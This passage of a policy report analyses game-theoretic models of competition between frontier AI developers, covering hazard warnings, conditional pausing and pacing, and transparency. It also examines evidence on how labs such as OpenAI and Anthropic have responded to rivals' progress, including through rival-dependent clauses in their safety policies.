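The rival gains 10 from accelerating if the developer is advanced and nothing otherwise. Accelerating also lowers the rival's payoff by 3, or by 6 if the hazard is real, because rushing is then more dangerous. Without any news, the rival expects to lose 1.4 by accelerating. A rival that knows the hazard is real benefits from accelerating only if it thinks the developer is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced.

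The developer's payoff from warning is

b − k − Kx.

Here b is the return from reporting, including better defences and any outside reward. The cost of preparing the report, k, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. The chance that the rival accelerates is x, and K is the developer's loss if it does. K is 3 for an advanced developer and 1 for any other, because an advanced developer has a valuable lead to lose. The developer warns if this payoff is positive, so for any given x, advanced developers warn less often.

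### Why the rival accelerates only some of the time

Suppose the return from reporting is 4. If the rival never accelerated after a warning, every developer with a hazard to report would warn when the cost of warning was below 4. Advanced developers would then send 70 percent of warnings, so the rival would do better to accelerate.

If the rival always accelerated, advanced developers would warn only when their cost was below 1, and other developers only when theirs was below 3. Advanced developers would then send only about 44 percent of warnings, too few to make acceleration worthwhile for the rival.

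In equilibrium, the rival accelerates just often enough that advanced developers send 60 percent of warnings, which leaves it indifferent between accelerating and waiting. For a hazard that makes the developer advanced with probability q, and a rival that accelerates when its belief is at least u, the chance of pursuit is

x = b / [K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)],

where K_H and K_L are the losses of advanced and other developers. The formula applies when q is greater than u, and x can't exceed 1. In the example, the expression in square brackets is 6.6, so a return of 4 gives a 60.6 percent chance of pursuit.

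Among developers that have found a hazard, 18.2 percent of the advanced ones issue a warning, compared with 28.3 percent of the others. When a report would cost 3, a developer that is not advanced publishes it, but an advanced developer with equally good evidence withholds it.

Ding also considers rivals that differ in how easily they can accelerate, for example because some have spare computing power. If the developer doesn't know how easily a rival can accelerate, it can't be sure whether that rival will pursue it, even though each rival makes a definite choice rather than choosing at random.

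Silence is only weak evidence in this example, because a developer that has found no hazard has nothing to publish. When the rival hears no warning, its estimate of the chance that the developer is advanced falls from 22 percent to about 20 percent, and the chance of a hidden hazard falls from 20 percent to about 16 percent.

If the return from reporting is 1 or less, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because everyone expects the rival to take any warning as a sign of advanced progress and accelerate. Ding argues that it is unreasonable to read a warning this way, because less advanced developers would gain from warning under a wider range of the rival's responses than more advanced developers would.

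### When a reward for warning backfires

In the example, a real hazard carries a 10 percent accident risk. Defensive work after a warning lowers this risk by 3 percentage points, but if the rival accelerates, that raises it by 4. A warning therefore reduces risk on average if the chance that the rival accelerates is below 75 percent. The table shows what happens as the outside reward rises.

| Return from reporting | Outside reward included | Share of hazard findings published | Chance of pursuit after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
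|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 4.0% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 1.725 | 13.1% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 21.2% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 6.25 | 38.3% | 100% | +0.077 |

These changes are small compared with the overall accident risk of 3.6 percent without any warnings. Even if developers published every hazard and the rival never accelerated, the risk would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. The example is more useful for showing the direction of the change in risk than its size.

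Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in this model. The developer would suffer from the accident too, so it warns only if it expects better defences to reduce the risk by more than pursuit raises it. Let L be its loss from an accident, σ the reduction from better defences, d the increase from acceleration, and J the purely commercial harm of pursuit. A developer with no outside reward warns only if

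L(σ − dx) ≥ k + Jx.

The right-hand side can't be negative, so σ must be at least as large as dx.

An outside reward s changes the right-hand side to k + Jx − s, which can be negative. The developer may then publish a warning that raises the risk, because the reward makes up for its own share of the danger. In the example, a modest reward still helps, because the developer would otherwise ignore how its warnings benefit other people. The best reward is 1.725. Above that, the harm from added pursuit exceeds the benefit of the extra warnings. Once the total return passes 4.95, an accident is more likely than if nobody could issue warnings.

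Publicity and legal protection for companies that report would have the same effect as government rewards. According to Ding, OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". If warnings do attract customers or investors, developers already have an outside reward, and voluntary warnings are no longer guaranteed to reduce risk.

A regulator that checked only the accuracy of the published warnings and the progress of the developers that sent them would not detect the problem. In each of the first three rows of the table, advanced developers send 60 percent of warnings, while the chance of pursuit rises from 11 to 61 percent across those rows. When rivals differ in their costs, the share sent by advanced developers does rise with the reward, but by less than it would if rivals did not respond.

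Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, also find that a moderate subsidy for disclosure works best, but for a different reason. In their model, firms compete to be first to invest in a risky project, and a moderate subsidy improves welfare by leading them to adopt different disclosure policies. They warn that encouraging all firms equally to disclose can backfire, especially when competition is severe.

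Requiring developers to publish every hazard would not solve the problem in Ding's example either. Advanced developers could no longer stay silent, so a rival would infer from each report a 70 percent chance that its sender was advanced. The rival would therefore always accelerate, and the overall accident risk would rise by 0.2 points.

### Adding a confidential channel

Ding next lets developers report to defenders without the rival finding out. Confidential reports reach fewer defenders, so they lower the risk by 2 points instead of 3. With the same outside reward of 3.25, the return is 3.75 for a confidential report and 4 for a public warning.

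An advanced developer loses 3 if the rival accelerates, so it prefers to report confidentially when the chance that a public warning leads the rival to accelerate is above 0.25/3, or 8.3 percent. If the chance were higher, every advanced developer would avoid public warnings, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate after one. If it were lower, no developer would report confidentially, and the rival would always accelerate after a public warning. The equilibrium chance is therefore 8.3 percent, down from 60.6 percent.

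Advanced developers now report 31.3 percent of their hazard findings, about a third of them confidentially. Other developers report 32.6 percent of theirs, all publicly. The reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 points. Public warnings, which are now more common and much less likely to provoke the rival, account for about 0.131 of the 0.159 points, and the confidential reports themselves account for 0.029.

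A confidential channel also protects against excessive rewards. When the return from a public warning is 7, adding one with the same outside reward again reduces the chance of pursuit to 8.3 percent. Under Ding's formulas, accident risk then falls by about 0.28 points instead of rising by 0.077.

However, these benefits depend on a similar reward for confidential reports. If the 3.25 reward for a public warning consisted entirely of publicity, a developer would get only 0.5 from a confidential report. No developer would use the confidential channel, and the chance of pursuit would stay at 60.6 percent. In the example, developers file confidential reports only if the outside reward for doing so is at least about 1.7.

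In a second equilibrium, developers send only confidential reports because they expect any public warning to provoke the rival. Accident risk then falls by 0.125 points, still much better than with public warnings alone. All these results assume that the confidential channel never leaks.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Ding assumes that news of a developer's progress makes catching up more valuable to its rival. If the lead were too large to overcome, the same news would discourage the rival, and advanced developers would have more reason to warn. But in Kocourek's model, a firm that is behind works less hard after its rival's breakthrough even though it could still win, so news of a lead may not provoke pursuit even when the rival could still catch up.

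The effect of a warning also depends heavily on how much the rival gains by catching up. In the example, the rival gains 10 by accelerating against an advanced developer. If it gained 8, a warning would never provoke it, and with a return of 4, warnings would reduce accident risk by 0.2 points. If it gained 12, the chance of pursuit would be 89 percent and warnings would raise the risk by about 0.017 points. Ding uses these numbers as an illustration and does not estimate them from data, so they can't show whether real warnings help or harm.

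The model also assumes that a warning carries no direct information about capability, but Anthropic's announcement included benchmark results, as Ding acknowledges. If every warning revealed whether its sender was advanced, then with a return of 4, advanced developers would publish only 8.3 percent of their hazard findings, and each of those warnings would provoke the rival and raise the risk. Other developers could warn without provoking the rival, so they would publish 33.3 percent of theirs. Overall, accident risk would fall by 0.048 points, twice as much as before. Adding capability results to warnings can therefore be safer on average, even though advanced developers, whose findings may matter most, would publish fewer of their findings.

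The result is worse if the rival knows which developers are advanced even without a warning, for example from a leaderboard. The rival then accelerates against every advanced developer, which raises accident risk by 0.64 points. Warnings no longer make the rival accelerate further, so developers publish more of them, but at a return of 4 this lowers the risk by only 0.2 points. In this example, capability transparency makes it easier to warn about hazards but still raises accident risk overall.

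Both companies also have to care about the accident. In the example, the rival would lose 100 in an accident and the developer 25. If the rival expected no loss, it would accelerate without waiting for a warning. If the developer ignored harm to outsiders, it might publish a warning that protected its own customers but led the rival to endanger other people, and the guarantee for unrewarded warnings would fail. The guarantee would also fail if the developer overestimated how well defenders would respond, since its willingness to warn shows only what it believes about the risk.

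To test the model on real companies, researchers would need evidence of what a rival would have done without the warning. Ding recommends comparing the rival's actions with the computing and release schedules it had before the warning. Researchers would also need to distinguish faster capability work from wider access for defenders, because a rival that gives defenders its tools after a warning may be reducing the risk.

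## How seeing rivals can help developers slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange.

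Both executives were describing conditional restraint, in which a developer holds back as long as its rivals do. This policy provides the strongest argument for transparency, because a developer can follow it only if it can see what its rivals are doing. The 2013 race model leaves out conditional restraint because each team chooses only once.

In a single race in the two-developer example, developers that know they are level both skip the safety test and get 0.60 each, instead of the 0.75 each would get if both tested. If they instead race repeatedly with new models, always level, each can promise to test until it learns that the other has skipped. A developer that breaks this promise gets 0.80 a round until its rival finds out and 0.60 a round afterwards. If each round counts for 10 percent less than the one before, the developer gains from breaking the promise only if it can hide the skipped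 tests for at least 14 rounds.

Knowing that they are level no longer forces the developers to skip, as long as each also learns soon enough what the other has done. But skipping in every round is still an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh reach versions of both results in each of their two papers, using models where a disaster ends everything.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* models two developers that advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and neither can restart after stopping. Each developer's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both developers' profits. The risk depends on how advanced the leading technology is and disappears once both have stopped, after which they keep earning from what they have built.

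A developer whose rival has already stopped should also stop once the rate of disaster exceeds the rate at which further development raises its profits. For example, it should stop if another month of development would raise all its future profits by 2 percent but carry a 3 percent chance of ending them. Fudenberg and Koh use the point at which two equally advanced developers first meet this condition as an upper limit on the race.

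If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, then in equilibrium neither takes the technology past this ceiling. A developer left on its own would stop at the ceiling, so each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too. Stopping together at the ceiling is better for both than continuing together past it, so either would gain by stopping. The same argument applies to any number of developers. The last one left would stop, so either of the last two would stop, knowing the other would follow, and so on.

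Perfect observation puts a ceiling on the race, but the ceiling depends on how strongly developers compete and may still be dangerously high. In one of the paper's examples, further development raises the total prize and can also raise a developer's share of it. If each share were fixed at half, both developers would stop at a technology level of about 1.0, and the example's formulas give a 22 percent chance of disaster by that point. With moderate competition over shares, the ceiling rises to about 3.5, and there is an equilibrium in which both developers reach it. The chance of disaster is then 78 percent.

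### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose a developer learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until then, it keeps advancing, so the rival that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. The delay therefore makes stopping first less attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh work this out for profits of exp(αA − βB), where A is a developer's own technology and B is its rival's. The number α measures how fast a developer's own progress raises its profit, and β how fast its rival's progress lowers it. The disaster rate λ is constant and greater than α, so both developers would like to stop together immediately. With a discount rate of r, stopping first is better than racing forever only if the average lag is shorter than

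(λ − α + β) / (rα).

In the paper's example, λ is 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and r is 0.1, so the average lag must be shorter than 15 units of time. This requirement is very lenient, because with an average lag of 15 the rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of learning of the stop before a disaster happens. Stopping first is still worth considering because a joint stop is worth 10 times the current rate of profit, while racing forever is worth about 1.2 times that rate.

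When the average lag in news is longer than the limit, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. Both developers stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, so endless racing is not inevitable. The limit is shorter for a less dangerous technology, because a developer has less to gain from ending the race. For example, it falls from 15 to 7 if λ is 0.6.

With faster news, every equilibrium in this example ends with both developers stopping, but they may stop late. Each would rather stop second, since the one that stops second keeps its lead. They can end up in a war of attrition, in which each continues past the point where both would like to stop together, hoping the other will stop first.

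This contest is short when developers learn quickly that a rival has stopped. With an average lag of 0.1 units of time, a developer whose rival has just stopped expects 9.5 times its current profit rate if it races until it learns of the stop. A developer that stops first expects 8.9 times that rate. Outlasting the rival is therefore worth about 0.6 times the current profit rate, while each unit of time that both continue costs each of them about 7.5 times that rate. Waiting longer than about 0.08 units of time would cost more than outlasting the rival is worth.

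Fudenberg and Koh prove that once news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the average lag, provided that a rival's progress always hurts the other developer and the risk stays bounded. But the guarantee is loose. In this example, it applies only when the average lag is below about 0.05, and at a lag of 0.01 it limits the expected overshoot only to 0.18.

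### Why faster news can make stopping harder

So far, each developer has been sure that its rival would respond sensibly to a stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers that suspect their rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Such a rival could be a company whose leaders do not believe in the danger. A developer's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

The two developers can then end the race in two ways. Both can stop at an agreed moment, before either knows whether the other has stopped, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also means that a developer loses less by breaking an agreement to stop together and racing on until the rival's stop is confirmed.

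The table shows both effects when trust is about 8 percent. The payoffs, calculated from the paper's formulas, are multiples of the current rate of profit.

| Average lag | Stop at the agreed moment | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first, without an agreement | Race forever against a rival that races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
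| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

When the average lag is 4, stopping at the agreed moment is better than waiting for confirmation that a rival has stopped, so an agreement to stop together can hold. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because no developer wants to stop first. When the lag is 1, waiting for confirmation is better, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first is still too risky, so endless racing is the only equilibrium. When the lag is 0.25, stopping first is better than racing forever, so one developer can stop and count on a willing rival to follow.

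At this level of trust, faster news therefore does harm before it does good. Endless racing is the only equilibrium when the average lag is between about 0.56 and 2.3. Even at a lag of 0.25, Fudenberg and Koh's result allows up to a 56 percent chance that two willing developers race forever.

Faster news has this effect only within a fairly narrow range of trust. By the paper's formulas, it can leave endless racing as the only equilibrium when λ is 1 and trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. The range depends on the danger. If λ is 0.6, the range is between about 34 and 42 percent, which is a plausible level of trust between rival companies.

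Building trust is therefore an alternative to getting news to rivals faster. Statements like those of Hassabis and Amodei could help if they convinced rivals, but a developer that never intended to stop could make them just as easily.

### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

The proposals that leading developers made in 2026 were mostly for pacing, which is milder than a permanent stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the second of the two papers, studies pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each developer can choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at a rate that may rise with how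 far that developer is past the threshold.

Profits take the same form as before, with α greater than β, so both developers earn more when both advance. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g. For two level developers that start at the threshold, the value of pacing forever, as a multiple of current profit, is

P = 1 / [r − g(α − β)].

If the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant λ, the value of both racing forever is

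R = 1 / (r − α + β + λ).

When the rate varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

Two cutoffs divide the cases. The lower is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth each developer gets when both race instead of pacing. The higher is (1 − g)α, the extra profit growth one developer gets from its own faster progress. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

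- If the hazard is below 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. Both developers earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the chance of losing everything.
- If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both developers prefer to pace together, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone.
- If the hazard is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. A developer that is ahead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival will never do so.

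These results use a strict definition of equilibrium. Each developer's plan must depend only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, and it must be the best response from every position, including those the developers would never reach if both followed their plans.

The plan that sustains pacing requires the leader to slow down or pause while its rival races to catch up. Once they are level, they pace together, because both can then hold back without either losing ground. In the 2013 model, by contrast, two developers are in the most dangerous position when they discover they are level.

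Pacing benefits the leader only if the rival responds. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is slightly ahead, at the safety threshold. Against a rival that always races, the leader gets 0.345 times its initial rate of profit if it races immediately, and 0.340 times if it paces until the rival catches up and then races. Pacing leaves it slightly worse off because it gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

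Pacing also has to begin early enough. Suppose the discount rate is 3, the hazard is a constant 0.9, and two equally capable developers have already passed the safety threshold. They can pause until safety catches up, but the danger continues during the pause. By the paper's formulas, pausing is worthwhile only if safety work needs less than about 0.12 units of time to catch up. If it needs longer, both developers prefer to keep racing, even if they can see each other's capabilities perfectly. Transparency may therefore not help if it arrives after developers have gone well past the threshold.

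### How late the news can be

The analysis so far assumes that developers see each other's capabilities immediately. In practice, a company may have a much stronger model in its laboratory than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suppose that each new model stays hidden for a fixed time L before the company deploys it. The model earns profits, creates risk and reveals its maker's capability only after deployment.

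Both developers pace as long as everything they see fits with pacing, and race forever once something does not. A developer that secretly starts racing builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh write the payoff from this betrayal as B(L). With a constant hazard, their formula simplifies to

B(L) = (1 − w)/a + w/b,

where a = r − α + βg + λ, b = r − α + β + λ and w = exp(−aL).

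Here 1/a is what the betrayal would be worth if the rival never found out, and 1/b is what it would be worth if the rival found out immediately. B(L) is a weighted average of the two, and a longer lag moves the weight towards the first. Pacing is an equilibrium as long as B(L) is no greater than P. In the middle range of hazards, the longest lag that sustains pacing is therefore the one at which

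B(L) = P.

Suppose again that α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is one half. P is then 0.4, and the condition becomes

exp[−(1.5 + λ)L] = 0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ).

The table gives the results for several hazards. They are a calculation from the paper's formula, not figures that Fudenberg and Koh report.

| Hazard λ | Payoff from pacing | Betrayal seen immediately | Betrayal never seen | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
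|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

Developers need more transparency to sustain pacing when the technology is less dangerous. At a hazard of 0.9, betrayal is only slightly better than pacing even if the rival never finds out, so developers can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, a secret lead is much more tempting, and the lag can be at most 0.09.

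Outside the middle range, the length of the lag makes no difference. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing is an equilibrium even if neither developer can see the other, because a secret lead isn't worth the danger. At a hazard below 0.5, no amount of transparency sustains pacing, because the profits the developers expect from going faster outweigh the danger. Racing is still dangerous in this range. At a hazard of 0.4, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is about 33 percent, and a disaster is certain if both race forever.

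Faster safety work can make pacing an equilibrium at hazards where transparency alone cannot. If the safety threshold advances at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the lower cutoff for the hazard falls from 0.5 to 0.25. At a hazard of 0.4, pacing then becomes an equilibrium for any lag up to about 0.40. Developers that pace give up less growth when the threshold advances faster, so they have less reason to stop pacing.

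Racing is an equilibrium at every positive lag. When two level developers are both racing, one that slows down alone falls behind without reducing the danger, because its rival still sets the pace of the most advanced technology. This result uses the ordinary test of equilibrium, which covers only positions the developers would reach, so racing passes it even at hazards where it fails the stricter test. In this model, transparency makes restraint possible, but developers that expect each other to race will still race, however well they can see each other.

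The lags in the table are in the model's units of time, which do not translate directly into months. If companies discount the future at 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 makes one unit equal to 30 years. A lag of 0.61 would then be about 18 years, and a hazard of 0.9 would be about 3 percent a year. But a company's own progress would raise its profits by only about 7 percent a year, far too slow for today's leading AI developers. If every rate in the model were ten times as high, the longest lags would be one tenth as long. The calculation shows how sharply the requirement tightens as the hazard falls, but it is not suited to setting a reporting deadline.

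### Seeing capability and seeing conduct

The two papers rely on different kinds of observation. In *Racing to Ruin*, a developer learns about its rival's conduct, specifically that the rival has stopped. Before then, the developer already knows the rival's capability, because both started level and advance at the same known speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a developer sees its rival's past capability and infers the rival's conduct from it. If that capability is higher than pacing would allow, the rival must have been racing.

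This inference is weaker in practice because real measurements are imprecise. Suppose tests can't detect a lead smaller than 0.1. In the example, a developer that races while its rival paces gains 0.5 per unit of time, so its lead goes undetected for an extra 0.2 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, this delay uses up about a third of the longest acceptable lag. At a hazard of 0.6, it makes pacing impossible even if developers publish their results immediately. A developer might also permanently keep a lead just too small for the tests to detect.

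Capability results are also poor evidence that a developer has paused. One that has released nothing for six months may have stopped training, or it may be training its strongest model yet. Its rivals can't tell which until enough time has passed for a hidden model to appear. With evidence about conduct, such as a confirmed halt to large training runs, they would know sooner, and could do so without learning which developer is ahead.

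Public leaderboards mostly cover models that companies have already released, so they do little to shorten the lag that matters in the second paper. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They give the example of embedding an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, in a company to track its internal research.

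A report on a rival's internal progress helps a developer check that the rival is holding back, but it also shows how close the two are. If the developers already expect restraint from each other, the report may serve mainly as a check. Otherwise, they are back in the situation described by the one-shot models, where news of a close race is a reason to cut safety. The same report could therefore raise accident risk before an agreement to pace and lower it afterward.

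### How much rests on the threat to resume racing

Conditional restraint works only if a betrayed developer can still hurt its betrayer. In both papers, a lead raises profits but never puts the rival out of business, so the rival can still punish a betrayal by returning to racing. If a hidden lead were enough to win the whole market for good, retaliation would come too late. The repeated two-developer example has the same weakness. If winning one race ended the series, the payoffs would be those of a single race, and both developers would skip the test whenever they knew they were level.

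Hidden models may also be more useful than Fudenberg and Koh assume. They treat a company as earning nothing from a model until it deploys it. But a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so a secret lead could grow faster than it does in their analysis. An unreleased model could also cause an accident inside the company before rivals learn that it exists.

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that greater danger can make restraint harder, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models it usually makes restraint easier. In Tan's model, two developers compete to deploy first, and a catastrophe would harm both. Because this harm appears in both developers' payoffs, it cancels out of the comparison that determines when they deploy. They may therefore deploy even when each expects to lose by doing so, and this happens under a wider range of conditions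 as the catastrophe becomes more harmful.

The difference probably depends on what a developer expects to happen if it holds back. If its rival will deploy anyway, waiting won't prevent a catastrophe, so the developer has no more reason to wait when the catastrophe would be worse. But if the rival will see its restraint and match it, they can avoid the catastrophe, and the worse it would be, the more reason the developer has to hold back. Warnings about danger may therefore slow a race more when developers can also see how their rivals respond.

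Developers must also agree on where the safety threshold is. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both developers know where it is and how fast it moves. Real developers disagree about how much safety work a given capability requires, and one that sincerely thinks its systems are safe could advance in a way its rival sees as betrayal. Under the plan in the paper, one such advance sets off a race that never ends. A more forgiving plan would keep honest disagreements from starting a race, but it would also give a dishonest developer more time to build a lead.

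## How frontier developers have reacted to rivals' capabilities

Evidence about how developers respond to a rival's progress is patchy, and much of it shows only that one event came after another. Showing that the rival's news caused a change requires knowing what the developer had planned and when the plan changed. The developer's own explanation helps, although companies have reasons to present their motives favorably. Faster work can be just as safe, so judging the effect on accident risk also requires evidence about testing and safeguards.

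### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many public benchmarks. About two weeks later, The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Altman told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising and agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December.

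The postponements are fairly good evidence that OpenAI was reacting to a rival, because they changed its existing plans. The evidence about the timing of GPT-5.2 is less clear. The Verge reported before the launch that OpenAI had moved the release forward from later in December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said at the launch that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red did not explain its timing. Both accounts could be true, since a company can release a long-planned model a week or two early. Neither shows whether OpenAI shortened its safety tests, and the projects that Altman postponed were commercial.

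OpenAI's pretraining progress later sped up, but the timing doesn't establish that OpenAI was responding to Google. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The change came three months after Gemini 3, but the analysis arranges models by release date, and OpenAI must have begun training them earlier. Only the date on which OpenAI approved the work could show whether Gemini 3 influenced it.

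### Reports of shorter testing

The best-known reports of reduced testing also concern OpenAI. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. The launch came the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some staff and outside groups now had only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved blamed competition, while OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

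These reports come closer than the code red to showing a loss of safety work, because they compare testing time before and after. But they don't link the change to any particular news about a rival, and automation would shorten testing even if OpenAI had no competitors. To tell whether competition or automation explains the change, researchers would need to know which tests OpenAI dropped, since automation should shorten testing without reducing what it covers.

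### A warning about cyberattacks

In February 2026, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security workers fewer restrictions. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software. The following week, OpenAI extended its programme to thousands of individual defenders and offered them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adjusted to refuse fewer security requests.

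The timing suggests that Anthropic's announcement had some influence, but OpenAI had already started the programme by then. The announcement probably brought the expansion forward if OpenAI had been planning in March to expand in the summer, but it would have changed little if the expansion was already planned for April.

Even then, it would not be a clear case of the faster research called pursuit in Ding's model. Giving defenders better tools can reduce risk, although a model that refuses less is also more useful to any attacker who gets through the vetting. OpenAI's pretraining progress had sped up by February, so the Mythos announcement cannot have started the speedup.

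### A rumour about a mathematics problem

The strongest evidence that news of a rival's success prompted new work comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by an unreleased model, that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years and carried a million-dollar prize.

In the blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how the work began. On 1 September, the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and it set its model to work on all the open ones. Its AI agents reached the Navier–Stokes result on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. That puts the start on 1 September or early on 2 September, within about a day of the rumours.

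The work behind the rumours was by two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had studied related problems for almost a year with the help of AI from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt. According to Buckmaster, he and OpenAI eventually agreed that it had done so in the previous few days, after hearing about the pair's work. They disagree about much else.

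OpenAI said the rumours inspired the effort, which is stronger evidence of their influence than the order of events alone. But it also cited a large improvement in its internal model, so it might have tried the same problems soon anyway. The rumours probably affected when it started and which problems it chose.

Hearing that a solution might exist was enough to make OpenAI react, as with the remark about the atomic bomb. It did not need a benchmark score or a copy of the proof. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts the pair had typed into its coding tool, and received no answer. If it had, the episode would partly be a case of leaked methods. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins.

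None of these accounts describes a change in OpenAI's safety work, but they show how quickly a developer can respond when it already has a strong model and only has to choose what to use it for. In the race models, a developer usually responds by building something more capable, which takes much longer.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In these cases, the company decided how to respond after the news arrived. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written some responses to rivals into their safety policies in advance.

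OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version allows the company to lower these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

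The argument for this rule is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already get dangerous instructions from one model, a second model that refuses to give them prevents little harm. It is weaker for accidents, because each poorly controlled system adds its own risk. If two systems each have an independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent.

If two developers both followed the rule and saw each other's safeguards accurately, they could not lead each other to weaken them, because the rule would let neither go below the other. But if one underestimated the other's safeguards, both could end up with weaker ones. Suppose each has safeguards worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the first developer believes the second's are worth only 0.6 and cuts its own to 0.65. The second can then cut to 0.7 and still be more protective than the first. Developers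 could prevent this mistake by showing rivals how strong their safeguards are, but not by showing only how capable their models are.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy formerly committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Time magazine reported that Anthropic now promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. The company also promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

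This makes Anthropic's estimate of its position relative to rivals part of its safety policy. As in the two-developer example, evidence of a clear lead gives the company a reason to delay, which disappears if evidence shows that a rival has caught up. A misleading ranking could therefore directly affect safety by persuading Anthropic's leaders that they had no lead that would allow a delay.

OpenAI's rule would be easier for outsiders to study than Anthropic's because it requires a public announcement. If OpenAI used the rule, researchers could compare the announcement's date with that of the rival's release and see which safeguard had changed. Anthropic could decide that it was not far enough ahead to delay, and outsiders might see no sign of that decision.

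In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) argues that both companies' policies should become widely mandated safety requirements, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. If a requirement bound every developer, they would have fewer occasions to weaken safeguards in response to a rival.

### A rival's accident and the call to slow down

News about a rival can also lead a developer to take more care. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei's reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that there had been a serious incident at OpenAI.

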